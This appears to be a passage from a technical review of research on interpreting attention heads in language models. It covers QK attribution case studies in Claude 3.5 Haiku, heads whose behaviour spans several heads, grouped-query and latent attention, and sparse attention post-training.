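*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for studying attention heads on a broad sample of text. The tool shows which positions a head attends to and applies QK attribution to pairs of positions that the researcher selects. Luger and colleagues used it on several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They picked the heads as case studies, so the results don't show how common each kind of head is.

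One induction head works on rhymes. In a poem, the word "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The largest interaction pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. A literal induction head would instead pair "the current token is X" with "this token follows X".

The OV circuit of this head works exactly as in literal induction. When the attended token is a line break, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict another. All the added flexibility is in the QK circuit. Other heads in Haiku match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, corresponding items in two lists, and related terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

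A table of exact token matches would miss all of these. A common test for induction heads, which measures average attention where a token literally repeats, would miss them too. Haiku's early induction heads often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Depth is a likely reason for the difference, because later heads can use properties that earlier layers have computed. Model size can't explain it, since the heads are all in the same model.

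### A head with three behaviours

Luger and colleagues also examined an early head they knew from previous work on how Haiku decides where to break a line. On a broad sample of text, the head attended from one line break to an earlier one, between the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and between the two pieces of a year. For example, Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from "776" back to "1".

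Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions of greatest variation and found a separate cluster for each behaviour. They treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because a direction with a lot of variation may not affect the attention score. Here the plots agreed with the attention patterns, and few examples fit none of the three behaviours.

For four-digit years, QK attribution paired a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit.

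An exact breakdown of a score on one text can therefore suggest a rule that is wrong for other texts. In this case, a researcher could find the exceptions by testing each of a thousand years, but a match on meaning has no such complete list of inputs to test.

### A head without a crisp description

Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. When Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on ordinary text, none of the examples where it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text by identifying what the model was about to mention.

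The head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud with no clusters. The OV circuit always copied content from the attended position. On the QK side, features for content the model had marked as relevant matched features indicating that the model was about to produce that content, but the features differed completely between a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue.

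Luger and colleagues then tested which features this head treats as similar by multiplying each feature's direction by the head's key weights and comparing the results. The features closest to "correct answer" marked other kinds of relevant content, even though their directions were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. For the head with three behaviours, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

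The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, very general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. They had looked at only a handful of examples, and their description was too vague to test, since "attends to relevant content" can fit almost any example after the fact. A usable description would have to let them predict which position the head will attend to.

### Attending to the city that doesn't belong

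The last case is a head in the middle layers that often attends between places and people. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim they are all in the same country, although one isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head ignored the relationship between cities and countries, the foreign city would get the most attention about 20% of the time.

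The head's weights help explain this preference. After subtracting averages, Luger and colleagues compared each country's query with the keys of cities. The average cosine was −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for others. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a cosine of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. O'Desky's result allows for such a reversal.

On real text, the pattern was much less clear. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others had attention between places in the same region, none of which stood out as foreign. In the most puzzling example, a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" from "Ivory Coast" attended to "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

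In QK attribution, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambia feature at "a". The word "a" has no connection with Zambia, so Luger and colleagues looked for a head that could have put the feature there. The only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They found an earlier head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambia features into the residual stream at "a". The later head then used those features as part of its key.

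This is K-composition, as in an induction head, but the earlier head passes on a fact about the topic instead of the identity of the previous token. A table of token pairs would give every "a" the same score.

To check the explanation, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with Lusaka, the Zambian capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Attention therefore tends to be higher when the country doesn't match the topic. But 0.27 is far below 0.87, so most of the attention in the original text depends on something more specific to Ivory Coast.

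Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places, and that their explanation of even those examples is incomplete. The 98% is high because the test sentences isolate one relationship. It doesn't measure how much of the head's attention on ordinary text that relationship explains. Because QK attribution doesn't cover competition in the softmax, it would also miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B".

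### Behaviours that span several heads

Some of these difficulties might arise because a single head is the wrong unit to explain. If several heads produce one behaviour together, each may look messy even when the behaviour is simple.

Jermyn and colleagues tested this in an 18-layer model with multitoken transcoders, which learn features for an entire attention layer. Each feature activates at one position, moves to later positions using its own mixture of the layer's real attention patterns, and then contributes to the output. A feature can therefore use several heads, but in a restricted version each feature could use only one.

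At the same reconstruction error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that heads share behaviours. The comparison favours the unrestricted version, since a method with more freedom should usually fit better. It also uses the original model's attention patterns, so it can't show whether a shared behaviour would make those patterns easier to predict.

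Behaviours may even span layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the values of the heads in layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for the two layers did at the same error. But in 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together.

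Bushnaq and colleagues, at the company Goodfire, approached the problem through the weights of their 67-million-parameter model. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top ,$$

where $v_c$ is the direction that a piece reads and $u_c$ is what it writes. Training favours pieces of which only a few matter on any one input. It also requires that removing the others, in any combination, should barely change the model's output. To enforce this, the training process searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

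A piece of the query matrix can write to all the heads in a layer at once. Let $u_c^h$ be the portion it writes to head $h$. Leaving out normalisation and the constant divisor, the score in that head is

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_c \sum_{c'} (v_c^\top x_i)\; (u_c^h)^\top R^{-\Delta}\, u_{c'}^h\; (v_{c'}^\top x_j),$$

where $c$ runs over query pieces, $c'$ runs over key pieces, and $R^{-\Delta}$ is the rotation for the distance between the positions. The layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely had 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, which gives 720 pairs per head. Feature dictionaries can have hundreds of millions.

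One pair is active on almost every token and raises the scores of nearby positions in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed its query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in all the heads that normally attended to them. Removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference. This experiment is stronger evidence that a piece works across heads than the sizes of the weights, which they considered only a weak sign.

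The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words, mostly at longer distances. The layer's main previous-token head, L1H1, takes part in both behaviours and gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Describing L1H1 only as a previous-token head would therefore leave out its second behaviour and the other heads that share the first.

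Some behaviours are shared by fewer heads. A query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" directs attention to an earlier "it" mainly through one head, with a small contribution from another. The model has only four layers, so sharing between heads doesn't require a large model.

The pieces are not yet an accurate replacement for the model. Using all of them raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Using only those that the method marks as important for each token raises it to 2.94–3.02, a level the original model reached after 8–12% of its training compute. These figures cover the MLP layers as well as attention, so the error of the QK circuits alone is unknown.

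*Weights Read and Write Features* applies a related method to one head at a time. In L4H11, a previous-token head in GPT-2 Small, editing the most important QK components weakened attention to the previous token at many positions. But the method didn't find a component for the signal "the token after John". Using more components per matrix might reveal one.

### Grouped-query and latent attention

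Many newer models also change how heads get their keys. In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. If head $h$ belongs to group $g(h)$, its score before normalisation and rotation is

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q^h x_i)^\top (W_K^{g(h)} x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values in each layer, so seven heads share each set.

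The score is still bilinear, and researchers can still calculate a separate $W_{QK}$ for every head. But all seven matrices read the same part of the residual stream at the key position, so the heads can look in different places only because their queries differ. A poor approximation of the shared key will affect all seven heads, and so will editing that key in an experiment. To test an explanation of one head, a researcher has to give that head its own edited copy of the key.

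In latent attention, each head makes the unrotated part of its key from the shared compressed vector $c_j = W_D x_j$, using its own matrix $W_U^h$. This part of the score then uses the combined matrix

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_U^h\, W_D .$$

Every head reads through the same $W_D$, so information that $W_D$ discards can't affect this part of any head's score. If the model normalises $c_j$, the formula contains another division, which researchers have to freeze or approximate like the others. Neither design seems to have a published figure comparable to the 25% for L10H7.

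In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that grouped-query attention makes models easier to study. He compared three sizes of Pythia, which has separate keys for every head, with three sizes of Qwen2.5. For each model, he removed heads one after another and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task.

| Model | Heads removed: John-and-Mary sentences | Heads removed: induction on random tokens |
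|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 |

Pythia-160M showed no measurable ability on the induction task, so its entry can't be used to tell how many heads share the work. Among the other models, the difference between the two families is much larger than any trend with size. This is evidence against the idea that behaviour always spreads over more heads as models grow.

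The evidence that grouped-query attention is the cause is weaker. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. If removing a head in Qwen2.5 means removing its shared keys and values, one removal disables a whole group, and the counts aren't comparable. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important heads for both the names task and a test of factual knowledge were in the first layer. Removing a first-layer head that the whole model relies on could hurt performance on many tasks without showing how the model does any of them. Venkatesh's control, removing a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule this out.

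Even if few heads matter, their attention may be hard to explain. The study counts heads and doesn't test a formula for their scores.

### Training models to attend to fewer positions

Researchers can change the model so that there is less attention to explain, instead of looking for a better approximation. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

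They added a gate to every connection between two positions. The gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it is open depends on the query and key:

$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big), \qquad \text{weight on } j = G_{ij}\, A_{ij} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $A_{ij}$ is the usual softmax weight. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss near a chosen target. Training automatically puts more emphasis on prediction when the loss rises above the target, and closes more gates when it is below.

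The gates also change the competition between positions. Whether a gate opens depends only on that pair's query and key, so other positions can't close it. Because the remaining weights don't have to sum to one, a head can attend to nothing and has less need to put unused attention on a position such as the first token. But the softmax denominator includes positions behind closed gates, so competition still affects the strength of the open connections.

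After this training, only 0.22% of the possible connections remained in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens, so 0.22% is fewer than ten connections per head. The original models had losses of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.25 for OLMo-7B, and the targets were 3.50 and 2.29. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo-7B largely kept its performance on a set of standard tests.

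The resulting circuits were smaller, with 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections across all the tasks in both models. For example, when GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the correct letter, down from 61.

Draye and colleagues also looked at why the remaining connections formed. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried most of the influence from "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Features for "opposite" and "large" influenced the keys most, and features for bracketed tokens influenced the queries most. With so few connections, calculating how each part of the model contributed took minutes instead of hours.

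Retraining increases the loss slightly, and as with removing LayerNorm, the explanation applies to the retrained model. The original may attend to different positions for different reasons. Because the training texts were short, 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo-7B, it's also unclear whether so few connections would be enough when a head has to find something thousands of tokens back.
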